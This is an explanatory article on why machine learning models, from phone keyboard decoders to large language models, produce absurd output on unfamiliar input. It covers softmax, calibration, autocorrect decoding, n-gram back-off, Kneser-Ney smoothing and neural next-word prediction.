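# Why machine learning models give absurd answers to unfamiliar input, from phone keyboards to large language models

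## What it means for a model to be far from its training data

A machine learning model is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote. Phone keyboards use small models to correct typing and suggest the next word, and chatbots use very large ones. Nearly all models return an answer to any input. When the input is unlike any of the examples, the answer can be senseless even if it is fluent or has a high probability. Researchers call such input "out-of-distribution".

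### Fitting a function to examples

Training means fitting a function. A developer chooses a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a computer adjusts them until the formula's outputs are as close as possible to the answers in the examples. The simplest case is a straight line fitted to the ages and heights of a group of children. The line is fairly accurate between the ages of two and sixteen, since children grow by about six centimetres a year, but it gives a height of more than four metres for a person of sixty. The arithmetic is correct. The line gives a height for any age, but the examples were all children, so none of them helped to make the height at sixty accurate.

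A model's training distribution is the range of inputs its training examples were drawn from, together with how often each occurs. An out-of-distribution input is one that would occur rarely or never in that distribution. Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues (2025), in *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data*, define the term more strictly for whole datasets. Test data are in-distribution if each combination of input and correct answer is as probable as it was in training, and out-of-distribution otherwise. The boundary is vaguer for a single input, because "rarely" has no natural cut-off. Arora, Huang and He (2021), in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, found little consensus on a formal definition for text. Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, concede that it is hard to name a dataset that is truly outside what a very large model has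 seen.

Developers usually check a model on examples that they held back from training. As the number of these examples grows, the model's average error on them approaches its average error over the whole distribution they were drawn from. A good score is therefore evidence only that the model does well on average on inputs of the same kind, in the same proportions. An input that turns up once in a million times barely affects the score, and inputs of another kind don't affect it at all. For example, the line through the children's heights would pass any test on other children, but such a test would not measure how well the line predicts the heights of adults.

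### Logits, softmax and the missing option

A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word or token, given the text so far. A token is a word or piece of a word that the model treats as one unit. The model that Google engineers describe in Wu, Xu and colleagues (2024), *Prompt Public Large Language Models to Synthesize Data for Private On-device Applications*, is a small one for Gboard, Google's phone keyboard: about six million parameters and a fixed list of 30,000 words. For every entry on its list a language model computes a raw score, the logit. A formula by the name of softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that sum to one. It raises the number *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by the total:

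$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Suppose, with invented figures, that a model has only three words to choose from after "I'll be".

| Word | Logit | *e* to that power | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| home | 2 | 7.39 | 66.5% |
| late | 1 | 2.72 | 24.5% |
| there | 0 | 1.00 | 9.0% |

Lowering every logit by ten, to −8, −9 and −10, does not change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. If very low logits meant that no word suited the context, softmax would discard that information and still give "home" 66.5 per cent. The exponential also magnifies gaps between logits. Doubling the original logits to 4, 2 and 0 would raise the probability of "home" to 86.7 per cent.

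The formula has to divide all the probability among the listed options, even if none of them fits. Tamang and colleagues give the example of a classifier whose only options are "cat" and "dog". When it is shown a fox, the two probabilities must still add up to 100 per cent. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and on average it gave its top digit a probability of 91 per cent. An even split of 10 per cent per digit, which a person might expect for noise, is uncommon in practice. Both Hendrycks and Gimpel and, later, Pearce, Brintrup and Zhu (2021), in *Understanding Softmax Confidence and Uncertainty*, observed that top probabilities tend to be somewhat lower on unfamiliar images than on familiar ones, so a lower top probability gives some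 warning that an image is unfamiliar, even when the figure is still misleadingly high.

A designer can add a "none of these" option. If it had a fixed logit of 0 beside the three words at −8, −9 and −10, its probability would be 99.95 per cent. In most systems, however, the model learns the score for "none of these" in training, as it does every other score, so the developer has to supply examples of unsuitable input without knowing what users will send. Language models have a related difficulty. A chatbot can produce the words "I don't know", but it is likely to do so only where training has made them probable relative to other continuations.

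### Three senses of confidence, and calibration

People call a model confident when it ranks an option first, when it gives that option a high probability, or when the software acts on that option without asking the user. One of these can be true without the others.

A suggestion bar might show three words with probabilities of 4, 3 and 2 per cent (the figures are again invented), while the other 91 per cent is spread over thousands of words that the bar has no room for. Another time, the first word alone might have 90 per cent. The bar looks the same in both cases because it shows only the ranking, so the user cannot tell a near-certain prediction from the most likely of several unlikely ones.

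Next-word predictors also often give their top choice a low probability, even on everyday typing. *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), which describes Google's system for training models on users' own phones, reports that a neural network raised the share of cases in which Gboard's top prediction was right from 13.0 to 16.4 per cent. The figures are old, but they show that even the neural network was wrong about five times in six. Many poor suggestions appear simply because several words could plausibly come next and the suggestion bar shows some of them.

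Engineers often separate predicting a word from deciding whether to act on the prediction. The same account describes using training to rank suggestions and, separately, to decide when to trigger them. *Federated Learning for Emoji Prediction in a Mobile Keyboard* (2019) also proposes a mechanism for deciding when to offer emoji, apart from the model that predicts which one. Autocorrection goes furthest, because the keyboard replaces what the user typed without asking. The designer chooses how strong the evidence must be before that happens, so of two keyboards with identical models, one could leave an odd word alone and the other could overwrite it.

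Confidence here means the probability that a model gives to its top answer. A model is well calibrated when its confidence matches how often that answer is right, which is not always the case. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a hundred predictions, each with a confidence of 0.8, of which eighty should be correct. To measure miscalibration, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more predictions.

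Guo and colleagues found that a deep image network of the time was considerably more confident than it was accurate, while the confidence of a much smaller network in a 1990s design about matched its accuracy. Part of their explanation is that a large network, once it classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, can still improve its training score by pushing its probabilities closer to 100 per cent. Neural networks need not be this overconfident, however. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) found that some of the newest image models were among the best calibrated, and that their calibration worsened less when the data shifted.

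A calibrated model can be wrong most of the time. If it gives each of its top suggestions a 4 per cent chance of being right, and four in a hundred are right, it is perfectly calibrated even though the user sees ninety-six wrong suggestions. Calibration is also an average over a set of inputs. Suppose a model gives 80 per cent confidence to each of a thousand answers, and gets 765 right out of 900 familiar inputs and 35 right out of 100 strange ones. Its overall accuracy is 80 per cent, which matches its stated confidence, but it is right only about a third of the time on the strange inputs.

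### Four kinds of unfamiliar input

The simplest kind is a rare word or phrase in otherwise ordinary text. A keyboard's language model gives a surname, a dialect form or a piece of local slang a low probability, so, as Tang explains in *Autocorrect and Beyond*, the keyboard tends to replace it with a more common word that has similar letters. At the extreme, the word never occurred in training. Wu and colleagues point out that if a word on the model's list is absent from the text of the first training phase, the model learns no representation for it in that phase. Ordinary web text contained 99.6 per cent of the 30,000 words on the list, but one batch of artificial chat they produced contained only 79.3 per cent, which left about 6,000 words without any example.

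Input can be far from the training data even when every word is common, because the kind of text is new. Web pages, for example, differ from phone messages, and Wu and colleagues tested how much this matters for a phone keyboard. They used a large language model to pick out web passages on subjects that people might discuss on their phones, and added artificial chat. A keyboard model trained on this mixture predicted the next word in real typing more accurately than one trained on the original web collection, by 22.8 per cent in the United States and 19.0 per cent in India, although the mixture was only about a fifth the size. These are relative gains, so a score of 10 per cent would become roughly 12.

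Models do not always do worse on a new kind of text. Arora and colleagues trained a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another, and its accuracy fell from 90.1 to 77.9 per cent when they tested it on a collection from other genres. But a model trained to tell praise from complaint in film reviews scored 93.8 per cent on those and 94.4 per cent on reviews of businesses, presumably because people praise a restaurant in much the same words as a film. Arora and colleagues use the term background shift for a change in subject or style that leaves intact the words that indicate the answer. They contrast it with semantic shift, where the input calls for an answer that training never covered, as when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers. Like a classifier of cats and dogs shown a fox, the system cannot give the right answer, however good it is at its original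 task, because that answer is not among its options.

Corruption, such as typos, makes familiar input unfamiliar. Suresh and colleagues put single-character typos into 5 per cent of the words in the questions of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, fell from 66.7 to 51.0 per cent. GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small OpenAI model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, fell from 91.3 to 86.5 per cent, even though it appeared from most of its written reasoning to have detected the typo. Accuracy did not fall in proportion to the number of typos. GPT-4o mini, another OpenAI model, lost about seven points when 5 per cent of the words had a typo, and only another six when three quarters did. These questions may not be strictly out-of-distribution, since the web is full of misspellings. To test a clearer case, Suresh and colleagues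 also trained a small model from scratch on simple stories that should contain no typos.

The last kind comes from the model itself. During training, a language model usually sees a passage written by a person and learns to predict each word from the true words before it. In use, it has to continue from its own earlier output. Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, warned that one bad choice can put the model in a state it never saw in training, where more bad choices quickly follow. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, had chatbots keep a running sum over many turns and altered the conversation record so that a chosen share of the earlier totals were wrong. They counted a turn as correct if the model added correctly to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. The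 more errors the record contained, the worse the models did at the hundredth turn. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned in writing before answering largely avoided it.

The two papers explain the problem differently. Bengio and colleagues attribute it to the model facing contexts unlike those it saw in training. Sinha and colleagues suspect something closer to imitation. Training rewards a likely continuation of the context, and the likely continuation of a page of mistakes is another mistake. If so, a context can cause errors even when the model can easily continue it.

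The four kinds overlap, and a misspelt surname in a text message may belong to three of them. An absurd result alone also doesn't show that the input was unfamiliar. Tang recalls that Apple's keyboard turned a very common swear word into "duck" for years, until iOS 17 changed this in 2023. The rarity of the word can hardly have been the reason. Personal dictionaries, word filters and software faults also produce ridiculous words, and to the user these look just like a model's errors on unfamiliar input.

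## How a keyboard decides which word was meant

Fingertips are wide compared with the keys on a phone, so many touches land beside the intended key. *Mobile Keyboard Input Decoding with Finite-State Transducers* (Ouyang, Rybach and colleagues, 2017) cites error rates of 8 to 9 per cent per letter. If errors were independent, a rate of 8.5 per cent would put at least one wrong letter in about 36 per cent of five-letter words. *Can Capacitive Touch Images Enhance Mobile Keyboard Decoding?* (Lertvittayakumjorn, Cai and colleagues, 2024) reports a lower rate. When 24 people typed on a Google phone, 5.67 per cent of their touches missed the intended key. They sat and held the phone in both hands, and the researchers excluded touches that landed more than about one key away, but the researchers also asked for extreme speed in a third of the typing.

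A keyboard decoder is the program that finds the words that best match a series of touches. Ouyang and colleagues described Google's decoder in 2017, and Sivek and Riley (2022), in *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, still called that description largely relevant. The decoder runs entirely on the phone. A key press should produce a visible response within about 20 milliseconds, and the language model should take up no more than 5 to 10 megabytes. That size limits the vocabulary to a couple of hundred thousand words, and Ouyang and colleagues give 64,000 as an example. Their language model was an n-gram model, which predicts a word from counts of short word sequences.

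### The rule for choosing a word

Suppose a user has typed "you're" and then touches the screen three times. The decoder needs the word that is most probable given both the touches and the context. Nobody has examples of every word typed in every sloppy way after every possible context, so designers split the problem in two with Bayes' rule:

$$P(\text{word}\mid\text{touches, context}) = \frac{P(\text{touches}\mid\text{word})\;P(\text{word}\mid\text{context})}{P(\text{touches}\mid\text{context})}$$

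This assumes that the context affects which word the user chooses, but not where the finger lands afterwards. The denominator is the same for every candidate word, so the decoder can ignore it and take the word with the largest numerator:

$$\hat{w} = \arg\max_{w}\; P(\text{touches}\mid w)\;P(w\mid\text{context})$$

The first factor, which measures how well the touches fit the word, comes from a spatial model, and the second comes from the language model. In *Handling Compounding in Mobile Keyboard Input*, Kabel, Hall and colleagues (2022) compare the rule to the basic equation of speech recognition, which uses sound instead of touches. In practice, the software adds logarithms instead of multiplying probabilities, which gives the same ranking.

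The denominator is the overall probability of the touches, so an unusually low value would be a sign of strange input. Without it, the decoder can find the best word on its list but can't tell whether that word is a good match, a weakness it shares with softmax.

### From a touch to a list of likely keys

The spatial model does not settle on one key per touch. It gives each key a score that falls with the distance between the touch and the key's centre, following a bell-shaped (Gaussian) curve. Sivek and Riley write the cost of a touch, where a low cost means a high probability, as

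$$\text{cost} = \min\left\{\frac{\Delta x^2+\Delta y^2}{2\sigma^2},\ \text{substitution cost}\right\}$$

Here Δx and Δy are the distances from the key's centre, in key widths and key heights, and σ controls how quickly the score falls. Before their study, Google used a σ of 0.55. With that value, a touch a quarter of a key width to the right of the centre of R has a cost of 0.10 for R and 0.93 for its neighbour T. If R and T are the only candidates, those costs correspond to probabilities of about 0.7 for R and 0.3 for T, even though the touch was well inside R.

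The substitution cost is the maximum penalty for reading a touch as a particular letter, however far from that letter the touch landed. The decoder can therefore correct a misspelling in which the wrong key is far from the right one, but it can also choose words that look quite unlike what the user typed.

People rarely touch the exact centre of a key, and they miss in different directions. Sivek and Riley had each phone adjust its assumed key centres to fit its owner's last 800 touches. The gains were small. The share of words that users changed after entering them fell by a relative 1.88 per cent for British English and 0.05 per cent for American English within the United States.

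### From keys to words

A finite-state transducer is a network of states joined by arrows, each of which carries an input, an output and a score. In Google's decoder, one such network, the lexicon, holds the spelling of every listed word as a path from key to key. Some keys are optional, so "Ive" leads to "I've". Another network holds the language model, and the decoder combines the two so that each path has a spatial score and a language score. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* that, because the complete combination would be enormous, the software builds only the parts close to the user's touches and discards paths with poor scores as the user types. It may therefore discard a word whose first letters fit badly before the later letters can improve the word's score.

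Ouyang and colleagues also allow for missing and extra letters. If the user types "farenheit", the decoder can move past the missing "h" in the word without using a touch. If the user types "truely", it can use up the touch for the extra "e" without moving forward in the word. In the version that Sivek and Riley describe, each of these moves adds a fixed penalty, and so does swapping two letters. Another common error is a missing space, which runs two words together. Zhang and colleagues mention users who skip the space bar or hit C, V, B or N just above it. The decoder therefore has to consider a word break at every touch.

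Each allowance of this kind lets a given series of touches match more of the listed words. This helps when the user meant one of them, but otherwise it gives the keyboard more wrong words to choose from.

### The literal, and the margin a correction needs

The literal is the exact string of keys the user touched. Google's network includes a path for every possible string of keys, so the keyboard can compare the literal with the listed words. If the literal isn't a listed word, a simple character-level model scores it based on its letters. The literal works as a "none of these" option, and the keyboard chooses it more often if the designer scores it more generously.

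When the user taps the space bar, the keyboard commits the word as typed unless the best suggestion's score is higher by some margin, in which case it commits the suggestion. Ouyang and colleagues illustrate the danger with "you're far", which a keyboard might change to "you're fat" because R and T are neighbours. They give no figures, so the comparison here uses the probabilities from the touch near R and invented probabilities for each word following "you're". The touches for "f" and "a" fit both words equally well, so they cancel out.

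| Word | Probability of the last touch | Probability of the word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| far | 0.7 | 0.002 | 0.0014 |
| fat | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.0030 |

"Fat" comes out about 2.1 times as likely as "far", so the keyboard would replace "far" even though the finger landed on R. To prevent such replacements, Ouyang and colleagues add a penalty for changing a word that is already valid. If the keyboard replaced a valid word only when the alternative was at least 3 times as likely, "far" would stay.

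The effect is easier to see as a shift in the border between the keys. With a σ of 0.55 and a language model that favours "fat" by five to one, the two words tie at about 0.01 key widths to the right of R's centre. Without a margin, almost any touch on the right half of R therefore produces "fat". The 3 to 1 rule moves the border to about 0.35 key widths from the centre. The physical edge of the key is at 0.5, so touches between those two points would still produce "fat".

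The margin also leaves more typos uncorrected. If the probabilities in the table were accurate, a user whose finger landed there would have meant "fat" about 68 per cent of the time, but the keyboard would still leave "far" in place. Ouyang and colleagues defend this by arguing that users are more annoyed when a keyboard changes a correct word than when it misses a typo. How large the margin should be therefore depends on how much worse a false correction is than a missed one.

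Some keyboards let the user set the autocorrect threshold. FUTO's *Keyboard shortcuts*, part of the manual for its phone keyboard, describes a slider on which a lower value brings more corrections and more miscorrections. Developers adjust such settings too. A code change hosted by e Foundation lowered the "modest" threshold in Android's open-source keyboard from 0.22 to 0.185, compared with 0.08 for the "aggressive" setting. Sivek and Riley write that in 2022, for most languages, Google's keyboard replaced what was typed if another word had a higher total score, unless some further criterion ruled it out. They don't list those criteria, and they mention newer modules that use more than the two scores.

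Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tested a safeguard that works on single keys. If a touch lands within a quarter of a key's width and height from the key's centre, their decoder accepts that key and ignores the language model. The decoder also considers only keys near the touch, which cut the candidates from 28 to 7 in one example. Adding these two rules and a language model to a touch model that used only the centre of each touch reduced the share of wrong keys from 4.22 to 2.87 per cent.

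### Why names and new words turn into familiar ones

An out-of-vocabulary word is one missing from the fixed list a model can output. Suppose a user types the name "Nima", which isn't on the list, and touches the exact centre of every key. The name "Nina" is on the list, and N is next to M on the keyboard. With a σ of 0.55, the touch on M favours M over N by about five to one. But if the character-level model gives "Nima" a probability of one in ten million and the language model gives "Nina" one in a hundred thousand, the combined odds favour "Nina" by about 19 to 1. The extra penalty for changing a valid word doesn't apply, because the keyboard doesn't count "Nima" as valid.

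Tang describes "I am not a typo", a British campaign by people whose phones kept changing their names. Typing more carefully may stop a phone from changing an ordinary word like "far", but often won't stop it from changing a name.

A word can also be on one list and missing from another. The neural language model that Zhang and colleagues added to Google's decoder in 2024 scores only 30,000 of the 170,000 words in the full lexicon. For the other 140,000, the decoder combines the probability of "some other word" in this context with a score for how common the word is in general. "Dear Mrs" therefore gives a rare surname no particular advantage over other rare words. Words outside both lists still depend on the literal and on words learned from the user. According to *Privacy-Preserving Transformers* (2025), Microsoft's SwiftKey similarly backs a 20,000-word neural model with a list of 64,000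 other words, which it scores by frequency alone.

Longer word lists cannot solve the problem in languages that form new words freely. Kabel and colleagues report that Google's keyboard could decode the German *Versicherungsvertreter* (insurance salesman) but not *Versicherungsvertreterin* (insurance saleswoman), because only the first was on the list. When a user types an unlisted compound carefully, the keyboard may keep it and underline it in red. It may also split the word in two, or replace it with a different word if one of its parts is also unlisted. Kabel and colleagues gave the decoder parts of words and rules for joining them. In simulated typing, the share of wrong words fell from 10.6 to 8.5 per cent in German and from 17.8 to 14.2 per cent in Danish.

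The lists are strict because text collections contain many misspellings, and a model that learned them all would suggest "gogle". Google therefore trains its keyboard models on a vocabulary that people have checked by hand. As a result, the keyboard treats a real new word like a common misspelling until someone adds the word. To address this, Ouyang and colleagues supplement the main model with words from the user's contacts and earlier typing. They think a person rarely needs more than 100,000 words, but which words those are may differ from person to person.

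### Why swipe typing is more exposed

In swipe typing, the user slides a finger across the letters of a word and lifts it at the end. The finger also crosses many other keys, so the decoder must classify each point on the path as a letter or as movement between letters. Ouyang and colleagues point out that on a QWERTY keyboard "pit", "pot" and "put" have the same path, a straight line from P to T. Their spatial scores are equal, so the choice depends entirely on the language model, which would probably choose "pot" after "coffee". Following the line more accurately would not help a user who wanted "pit".

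Swiping also produces no literal, because a path across a dozen keys does not spell anything. The decoder therefore has nothing to fall back on when the intended word is missing from its list. Ouyang and colleagues say that swipe input typically does not allow out-of-vocabulary words. *DuSK* (2025), a study of text entry on touchpads, notes that phone users can switch to tapping for such a word, but they must first expect the problem or see the swipe fail.

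Newer models have not removed the ambiguity. In *FUTO Swipe*, Miller and Kostarevas (2026) trained a neural decoder on more than 900,000 donated swipes, and its first choice was right for about 93 per cent of swipes from people outside the training set. They had added all the test words to the decoder's word list, so the result excludes errors on unlisted words. The remaining errors come partly from the keyboard's layout. R lies between T and E, so the ideal paths for "stream" and "steam" are almost identical. A user who means "stream" can linger on the R, or hope that the keyboard infers the word from context.

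Miller and Kostarevas also tested the model on ClearFlow, a layout with five rows that spreads the letters out more. The model had not been trained on any real swipes from this layout, but it identified the right word for 96.8 per cent of them, against 92.9 per cent on the QWERTY layout it had trained on. QWERTY was harder for the model because more words have similar swipes on it.

The model did well on ClearFlow because the researchers rotated, stretched and flipped the swipes together with the keyboard during training, so it could not rely on keys being in fixed places. A version trained without these changes scored 93.9 per cent on QWERTY but only 3.2 per cent on ClearFlow. Since the decoder can output only words on its list, its mistakes on the new layout were correctly spelled words that had little to do with what the user meant. In this case the unfamiliar input does explain the failure,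 and a test on QWERTY alone would not have revealed it.

### How later words change earlier ones

The best choice for a word can change after the user commits it and types the next one. Ouyang and colleagues give the example of "food luck", where the user probably meant "good luck" and touched F instead of the neighbouring G. Suppose the touch again gives 0.7 to F and 0.3 to G, and that "food" and "good" have probabilities of 0.001 and 0.002 at the start of a message. "Food" scores 0.0007 and "good" scores 0.0006, so the keyboard keeps "food".

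Then the user types "luck". If the language model gives this word a probability of 2 per cent after "good" and 0.001 per cent after "food", "good luck" is ahead by about 1,700 to 1. Older keyboards could not use this evidence, because they treated a word as final once the user tapped the space bar. Google's decoder could keep the alternatives and change the earlier word. In one test sentence it first wrote "a while lot" and then corrected it to "a whole lot".

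The same mechanism can replace a correct word with a wrong one. If someone named a cookery competition "Food Luck", the keyboard would change "Food" to "Good" after they had typed both words, and they may not notice. If the decoder wrongly decodes the second word as "luck", that error also counts as evidence against a correct "food". Ouyang and colleagues warn that such changes can surprise users and take time to undo. They suggest changing only the most recent words, and only when the decoder has very high confidence in the replacement.

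### How often the decoder is wrong

Ouyang and colleagues tested the decoder by asking people to tap and swipe English sentences on a phone, with more than 3,000 words for each method. The sentences came from transcripts of speech. The researchers asked participants to type quickly and ignore their mistakes so that the data would contain natural errors. The test compared Google's previous decoder with the new one, with and without the ability to change earlier words.

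| Decoder | Wrong words, tapping | Wrong words, swiping |
|---|---|---|
| Previous decoder | 6.31% | 11.90% |
| New decoder | 5.78% | 11.51% |
| New decoder, able to change earlier words | 5.07% | 9.20% |

Swiping produced nearly twice as many wrong words as tapping, and benefited more from changes to earlier words. This would be expected if the language model decides more of the words in swiping than in tapping. The differences for tapping are small. With about 3,000 words, the drop from 5.78 to 5.07 per cent is roughly 21 fewer wrong words. The figures do not separate typos that the decoder failed to correct from correct words that it ruined, so they do not show how often autocorrection made things worse.

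Zhang and colleagues at Google have since replaced the n-gram model with a small neural network that uses more context, and tested it on millions of users. The share of words that users changed during or after typing, which ranges from 4.5 to 7 per cent, fell by a relative 0.26 to 1.19 per cent, depending on the language. That is fewer than one word in a thousand, although Google considers even smaller gains significant in such a heavily tuned system. A better language model can do little about a word it has no entry for, and the 20-millisecond limit restricts how large the model can be.

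Experimental decoders now use large language models as well. *KeySense* (2026) describes one for smartphones that still combines evidence from the touches with predictions from context. Zhang and colleagues explain why Google had not moved to a single neural network for the whole task. Engineers can correct a mistake in the present system by adjusting a weight, and that system contains a decade of knowledge about typing errors that is hard to build into one network.

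The word list also limits the kind of nonsense a keyboard can produce. *Neural Networks for Text Correction and Completion in Keyboard Decoding* (Ghosh and Kristensson, 2017) includes examples from a transformer, the type of network behind today's chatbots, that corrected text letter by letter without such a list. It turned "couks you tru ringing her" into "coucks your ringhing ing", and changed the correct phrase "no material impact" to "no material micat". Ghosh and Kristensson chose these examples to show the advantages of their own model, and the networks were small by current standards. Google's decoder could not have produced "micat", because it can output only words it has stored or the keys the user touched. Its false corrections are real words, so they are easier to overlook before sending a message.

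## Why chains of suggested words turn into nonsense

When a keyboard corrects a word, it can use the user's taps to rule out most of the alternatives. When it suggests the next word, the user hasn't typed any of that word's letters, so the keyboard can use only the context. A wrong suggestion does little harm, because the user can ignore it and keep typing. But if the user accepts one suggestion after another, the words can form a sentence that makes no sense, even if each was plausible when it was suggested.

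### Predicting the next word from counts

An n-gram is a sequence of *n* words. A trigram model, for example, predicts the next word from counts of three-word sequences. If "see you" occurred 1,000 times in the training text and "tomorrow" came next in 150 of those cases, the estimate is

$$P(\text{tomorrow}\mid\text{see you})=\frac{C(\text{see you tomorrow})}{C(\text{see you})}=\frac{150}{1000}=0.15$$

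where *C* stands for the count.

Longer sequences take in more context, but most possible sequences never occur in any training text, and a phone has room for only some of those that do. *Federated learning for mobile keyboard prediction* (Hard et al., 2018) describes the model that Google's keyboard then used for English. It stored 1.25 million n-grams of up to five words, including 164,000 single words. Those words can form about 27 billion different pairs, so the model stored fewer than one in 20,000 of them. *Federated Learning of N-gram Language Models* (2019) adds that keyboards typically store the longer sequences for only part of their vocabulary.

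The usual remedy is back-off, which means estimating the next word from a shorter stretch of context when the longer one was never seen. Singh (2020), in *N-Grams and Language Models*, gives the rule for a trigram model: if there are not enough trigrams, use pairs, and if there are not enough pairs, use single words. For pairs of words, where *v* is the previous word and *w* a candidate for the next, it looks like this:

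$$P(w\mid v)=\begin{cases}\dfrac{C(vw)-d}{C(v)} & \text{if the pair } vw \text{ occurred}\\[2ex]\alpha(v)\,P(w) & \text{if it did not}\end{cases}$$

The discount *d* takes a little probability away from the pairs that occurred, and α(*v*) shares it out among those that did not.

Back-off always produces an answer, but only by ignoring words the user has typed. Suppose someone types "I can't see without my reading" and the model has no entry for "my reading". It backs off to "reading" alone, which is usually a verb, and may suggest "the". "Reading the" is a common pair, but "my reading the" is awkward English. The model can make this suggestion because "my" no longer affects its prediction.

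### "Kong" or "glasses"

The last step, to single words, can go wrong in another way. *Kneser-Ney Smoothing*, part of Jurafsky and Martin's textbook on language processing (2026), uses the same sentence, "I can't see without my reading ___". A person would expect "glasses". If the training text contains neither "reading glasses" nor "reading Kong", plain back-off compares the two words by their overall frequency, and "Kong" may well be more common because of "Hong Kong". The model then ranks "Kong" above "glasses", even though "Kong" almost always follows "Hong".

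Kneser-Ney smoothing, which Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney published in 1995, replaces the overall frequency with a different count. It measures how many different words a word has followed:

$$P_{\text{continuation}}(w)=\frac{\text{number of different words seen before } w}{\text{number of different word pairs seen}}$$

The reasoning is that a word that has appeared after many different words is more likely to appear after a new one. The comparison below uses invented figures for a training text of one million words and 200,000 different word pairs.

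| | Kong | glasses |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 500 | 100 |
| Share of all words | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Different words before it | 2 ("Hong", "King") | 60 |
| Continuation probability | 0.001% | 0.03% |

By overall frequency "Kong" is five times as likely as "glasses". By continuation probability "glasses" is thirty times as likely as "Kong".

The full formula that Jurafsky and Martin give mixes the two kinds of evidence for every word, where back-off would switch between them:

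$$P_{KN}(w\mid v)=\frac{\max(C(vw)-d,\,0)}{C(v)}+\lambda(v)\,P_{\text{continuation}}(w)$$

Neither "Kong" nor "glasses" has occurred after "reading" here, so the first term is zero for both. The weight λ(*v*) is the same for both because it depends only on the previous word, so the ratio stays at thirty to one in favor of "glasses".

The discount *d* has an empirical basis. Jurafsky and Martin reproduce a 1991 study that counted word pairs in 22 million words of news reports, then in another 22 million. Pairs that occurred four times in the first half occurred 3.23 times on average in the second, and pairs that occurred nine times averaged 8.26. Subtracting 0.75 from the first count comes close to the second-half average for every count from two to nine. Pairs that never occurred in the first half averaged only 0.000027 occurrences each in the second, but there are billions of such pairs.

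Kneser-Ney smoothing makes a better guess in an unfamiliar context, but its calculation doesn't connect glasses with eyesight. In "see without my reading ___", it would score "things" above "glasses" because "things" follows more different words. A five-word model could use "see", four places before the gap, but only if its training text contained "see without my reading" followed by some word.

### From counts to neural networks

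A recurrent neural network reads a text one word at a time and carries forward a list of numbers that summarises what came before. It has no fixed cut-off after four words. It also represents each word as a list of numbers, so it can treat a new combination of words like similar combinations from its training.

Hard and colleagues trained such a network for Google's keyboard. It had 1.4 million parameters and took up 1.4 megabytes on the phone. More than two thirds of the parameters were used to represent words, so the researchers limited the list to 10,000. They used federated learning, in which each phone adjusts a copy of the model to its owner's typing and sends only the parameter changes to a server, which averages them across phones. Phones took part only while idle, charging and on an unmetered connection. Training took four to five days and used 600 million sentences from 1.5 million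 phones.

| | n-gram model | Network trained on phones |
|---|---|---|
| Top suggestion right, logged text | 13.0% | 16.4% |
| One of three suggestions right, logged text | 22.1% | 27.0% |
| Top suggestion right, live use | 5.24% | 5.82% |
| One of three suggestions right, live use | 11.05% | 13.75% |
| Suggestions that users tapped, live use | 2.13% | 2.35% |

The live figures are lower partly because they include times when someone opened the keyboard but typed nothing. Hard and colleagues stress that the network did better even though the n-gram model had more than ten times the vocabulary and also used the user's contacts and typing history. Still, users in the live test tapped fewer than one in forty suggestions.

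The network's word list includes an entry for "some word that is not on the list", which the network learns to predict like any other. But the software ignores that entry's score when it chooses suggestions. After "My name is", the network could correctly give most of the probability to an unlisted name, and the suggestion bar would still show three listed words. *Federated Learning Of Out-Of-Vocabulary Words* (2019) notes that a word missing from the vocabulary cannot appear on the suggestion bar.

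In *Now It Sounds Like You*, Wang, Shenoy and colleagues at Meta (2023) measured how often this limit applies. A list of 5,000 common words missed 8.8 per cent of the words in Reddit comments, and a list of 10,000 missed 5.5 per cent. The shorter list missed only 0.2 per cent once the researchers added as many as 1,000 of each user's own frequent words, but one of the top three suggestions was right only 2.1 percentage points more often. Missing words therefore explain only a small part of the wrong suggestions.

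Google's design lasted for years. *Two Models are Better than One* (2022) describes a model extracted from the keyboard app. The model had the same kind of network, also with 670 internal units, and a list of 9,502 words. *Private Federated Learning in Gboard* (Zhang, Ramage and colleagues, 2023) reports that Google was still using federated learning for next-word prediction that year. By 2024 the word list in Google's keyboard model had grown to 30,000 words.

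Apple announced in June 2023 that word prediction in iOS 17 would use a transformer (Fortune, 2023). A transformer can use every word in its context window directly instead of relying on a running summary. Jack Cook, a programmer, then examined the same feature in a test version of Apple's desktop system. In *A look at Apple’s new Transformer-powered predictive text model* (2023), he estimated from the sizes of the model's layers that it had about 34 million parameters in six blocks, with a vocabulary of 15,000 tokens that included 100 emoji. The smallest version of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, has 117 million parameters in twelve blocks. Cook inferred his figures from files on his computer, and they describe the 2023 software.

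*Apple Sharpens Its GenAI Profile* describes a much larger model, with 3 billion parameters, that Apple later built for its devices. App developers can use it for general tasks. That does not mean the keyboard uses it, since a keyboard has to respond to every key press within a few hundredths of a second.

Cook found that Apple's feature offered suggestions less often than he expected. It mostly completed single words and offered several at once only when they were very obvious. In an early test version, he could also read suggestions that the keyboard would normally have hidden. He typed "Today" and took the top suggestion each time. The result began "Today is the day of the day and the day of the week" and continued in the same way. Users of the finished product would rarely have seen this, because it showed so few of the model's suggestions.

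### Training text that differs from messages

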